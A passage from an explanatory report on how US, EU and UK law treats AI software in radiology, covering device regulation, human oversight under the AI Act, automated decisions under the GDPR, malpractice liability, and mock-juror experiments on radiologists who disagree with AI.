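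American law therefore depends more on what goes into the software than on how close its output comes to treatment. A program can be exempt if it lists approved chemotherapy drugs for a cancer that a pathologist has confirmed, but not if it circles a possible nodule on a scan. This makes some sense, because an oncologist can compare a list of drugs with the guidelines, while a radiologist can't check how a network arrived at a score.

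The exemption could still cover software that uses image scores indirectly. The FDA counts both a radiologist's BI-RADS category and a summary of a legally marketed detection program's findings as medical information. Another program could use that summary to suggest the next step without analysing the image itself. To qualify, it would still have to let the doctor check the basis for its advice, which would be difficult if the basis was a score nobody could explain.

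The FDA also cites automation bias, which it says increases when people must act urgently and have no time to consider other information. It therefore doesn't exempt software meant for critical, time-sensitive decisions from device regulation, so a stroke alert would be a device even if it didn't analyse a scan.

### European device classes

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has four risk classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in Class IIa. It is in Class IIb if a decision based on it could lead to surgery or a serious deterioration in health, and in Class III if the result could be death or irreversible harm. An independent certifier, called a notified body, must assess any device in Class IIa or above.

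A strict reading would put a lot of cancer software in Class III because a missed cancer can be fatal, but under European guidance the class also depends on how serious the patient's situation is and how much the software's output determines the decision. Class IIb includes ChestLink and Vara's software, which can both close cases on their own, and a2z-Drafter, which prepares findings for a radiologist to review. A patient therefore can't tell from the class whether a clinician will look at her scan, and would need to know the software's intended use.

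### Does the AI Act require a human to read each case?

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include medical AI that a notified body must assess. Under Article 14, makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

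Awareness may not help much, since the early-stage residents in Dusunceli Atman's experiment trusted the misleading risk figures less but often followed them anyway. Article 26 adds a more practical requirement that organisations using a high-risk system give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The booking clerk in the invented case of the man with the cough had no authority to change anything.

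These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment. Software already on the market when the duties begin will come under them only if its design changes significantly.

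In December 2025, the European Commission proposed that the high-risk duties should not apply directly to medical devices and that device law should introduce AI requirements instead. Parliament and the member states would have to agree to this.

Vara interprets the AI Act as requiring a human "on the loop", who supervises the system without approving each result. This is probably the better reading of Article 14, which requires oversight while the system is in use, in proportion to its risk, its autonomy and the setting. The article requires separate confirmation of each result only for certain systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, and not for medical scans. At least two people must normally verify a match from those systems before anyone acts on it.

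The opposing argument is that the overseer must be able to disregard or reverse the output "in any particular situation", and if nobody looks at a mammogram, nobody can disagree with its "normal" result. Vara's monitoring system can return a whole site to full reading, but that doesn't help a woman whose cancer the software passed as normal the month before. A screening programme could partly meet this objection by letting doctors reopen a closed case, for instance when a woman reports a lump. The courts have not settled the question.

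### When a probability score counts as a decision

European data protection law limits automated decisions whether or not the software is a medical device. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, but a company can't avoid the article simply by calling its output a score.

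In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about the data behind her score. The agency gave her only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case.

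The judges worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the lender would be unable to explain it.

The judgment concerned credit, so applying it to a scan means arguing by analogy. If a hospital's software gives a patient's X-ray a low triage score, it is automatically processing personal data to evaluate the patient's health, which the GDPR counts as profiling. The score may also be a decision, depending on what the hospital does with it.

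| Use of the low score | Influence on what happens | Automated decision? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A radiologist reads the X-ray fully and sees the score | Partial | Probably not |
| A radiologist signs off 80 low-scoring X-rays with hardly a look | Nearly total | Probably |
| The software closes the case unread | Total | Very likely |
| A booking system refuses a CT scan because of the "normal" result | Total | Very likely |

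Override rates would be useful evidence of whether radiologists make their own decisions, at least for positive results. In PRAIM, radiologists rejected just over half of the safety-net alerts, which suggests that they did. High agreement on negative results, as in the blood-clot study, is weak evidence either way.

The effect on the patient must also be significant. European data protection authorities cite decisions about access to health services as an example. Refusing a CT scan or closing a referral would probably qualify. Delaying a routine X-ray by three days might not, but a much shorter delay could be significant for a stroke patient.

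A hospital also differs from SCHUFA in that it usually controls both the score and the decision. The gap in legal protection that worried the court may therefore not arise, since the patient can take her complaint to the hospital. But a hospital that closes cases automatically would fall under Article 22 even without the SCHUFA ruling, because it would be making an automated decision itself.

If Article 22 of the GDPR applies, a hospital faces a stricter test than a bank because scans are health data. The hospital needs either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, together with safeguards for the patient's rights. Certifying the software as a medical device does not replace the consent or the law. A European screening programme that wanted to leave some mammograms unread by a human might have to ask each woman for her consent or get its parliament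 to pass a law.

### Who may evaluate an X-ray in the United Kingdom

The UK's main obstacle to autonomous reporting is the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017, which require a hospital to make sure that a person evaluates the outcome of each medical exposure and records the result. That person doesn't have to be a radiologist, as the hospital can authorise a reporting radiographer or another trained professional. Software isn't a person in law, so it can help with the evaluation but can't do it alone, even if it is certified for autonomous use.

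These regulations cover X-rays, mammograms and CT, but not MRI, ultrasound or photographs, which involve no ionising radiation. They therefore don't cover Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme, which has used software for more than a decade to filter out photographs with no sign of disease. The scope of the regulations has little to do with how dangerous a missed diagnosis would be, since a tumour missed on an MRI scan can be as serious as one missed on a CT scan.

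British policy on mammograms is also cautious. In February 2025 the government announced the EDITH trial, which is due to involve nearly 700,000 women. It will keep a human reader and test whether AI would allow one specialist to do the reading that now takes two.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the UK's version of Article 22. The new version loosens the limits on automated decisions in many fields but keeps tight restrictions on those that use health data. A decision counts as automated if no human was meaningfully involved. A radiologist who signs off 80 X-rays without looking at them properly might not meet that standard.

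### Who answers for an error

Device law determines what a company may sell, while courts decide who pays if a patient is harmed. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*, which draws on Romanian practice, explains that a radiologist is liable only if the patient suffered harm, the radiologist's conduct caused it, and the radiologist was at fault. American and German law use a similar test, which compares the doctor with a reasonably careful colleague.

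Following the software is not a complete defence, and overriding it is not negligent in itself. A radiologist who accepts a "normal" result despite an obvious mass may be at fault, but dismissing a mark that turns out to be correct may not be negligent if most careful radiologists would have done the same.

The hospital and the software's maker can also be liable. In the invented case, the radiologist might be liable for signing off the X-ray too quickly, and the hospital for giving her 80 X-rays to sign off and for a booking rule that ignored the patient's symptoms. A claim against the maker would concern a defect in the software. The tumour was hidden behind the heart, so the maker could argue that missing it was within the software's stated error rate.

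Claims against makers should become easier in Europe. A new EU directive on defective products explicitly covers software and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. The patient doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, and a court can presume a defect if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove one. The Commission proposed a separate law on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

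Radiologists disagree about how to divide legal responsibility for a bad outcome. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to take responsibility and 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. There is no radiologist to blame if none has seen the scan, but a manufacturer can accept liability, as Digital Diagnostics does for the output of its autonomous eye test. The company also carries malpractice insurance.

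### What mock jurors think of a radiologist who disagrees with AI

In the United States, juries often decide whether a doctor was negligent. Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues tested how AI affects that judgement. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 members of the public. They read about a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in the brain or an abnormality in the chest, and decided whether the radiologist was liable. The researchers randomly varied what they were told about AI. These are the results for the brain bleed:

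| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
| --- | --- |
| No AI was involved | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time. Participants were much more likely to blame her when the AI had correctly flagged the image, and slightly less likely when the AI had made the mistake too. Bernstein thinks people may expect AI to be nearly perfect, and the effect of the error rate fits that explanation.

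The second experiment tested whether the reading order matters. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (2026), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues gave 282 people a case about a 50-year-old with symptoms of a stroke. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. Doctors then gave the patient t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can make bleeding worse, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage.

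Half of the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others read that the radiologist had interpreted it first without the AI and then again with it, reaching the same conclusion both times. In the first group, 106 of 142 (74.7%) said the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) in the second. Allowing for chance, the true difference is probably between about 11 and 33 percentage points.

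AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the second figure is close to the earlier result for a radiologist working without AI. Reading the scan independently first seems to have removed most of the penalty for disagreeing with the software. The experiment did not test whether an independent first reading would help when the AI also misses the bleed.

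The participants answered questions online. Real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides and discuss the case together, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. The percentages are therefore better evidence of what shifts people's opinions than of how often radiologists would lose.

### Do doctors judge one another differently?

In Germany, judges decide malpractice cases and rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such experts would react to AI as jurors do. The study repeated an experiment from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors.

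The case concerned chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, not imaging. The doctor either accepted or rejected the AI's recommendation, and the patient was harmed after receiving either the standard dose or a different one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. Grouping the average ratings by dose separates the effect of the AI's advice from the effect of the dose.

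| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults | German adults | German doctors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Give this dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Give a different dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Give this dose | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Give the standard dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, which is impossible on this scale.)

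Among the American adults, the AI's support added 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave. Among the German doctors, it added 0.76 points when the dose was unusual. The smaller difference it made for the standard dose could be due to chance. The AI's advice still affected the German doctors' judgments despite their medical training, so replacing juries with experts might not remove the pressure on treating doctors to follow it.

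### The incentive to agree

Jurors may judge a radiologist more harshly for wrongly dismissing a software flag than for missing the same abnormality at a hospital that had never bought the software. By Bernstein's figures, 100 trials over misses like the brain bleed would end in about 75 verdicts for the patient instead of 56. An unnecessary follow-up test, by contrast, seldom leads to a lawsuit. Two radiologists in Kim's aneurysm study gave this kind of reason when they said they would follow up marks they doubted.

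The incentive is different when the software finds nothing. A radiologist who is confident she sees a tumour will still report it, since missing it could bring a lawsuit whatever the software found. But if she is unsure, the software's negative result gives her some protection from liability. Jurors were most lenient when the AI had made the same mistake and they knew its error rate. The patient fares worst in this case, because neither the radiologist nor the software has found the disease.

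Telling jurors how often flags are false could reduce the pressure on radiologists to follow them. In the Norwegian screening data, about 94% of the women who received Transpara's top score had no cancer. A jury that knew this would understand that dismissing a flag is usually correct. It would still have to decide whether the radiologist had good reasons to dismiss the flag in the case before it.

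Radiologists can also protect themselves by reading each scan first without AI. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein describes a trade-off between lower legal risk and longer reading time, which each practice has to weigh. The legal benefit may be larger than the medical one, since radiologists in Pesapane's experiment often abandoned correct first readings.

A recorded first reading could also be used against the radiologist. If she first wrote "suspicious" and changed it to "normal" after seeing the software's result, the patient's lawyer could show the jury that she had noticed the cancer and then dismissed it. Bernstein's experiment doesn't show how jurors would react to a change of mind, because the radiologist in it gave the same answer both times.
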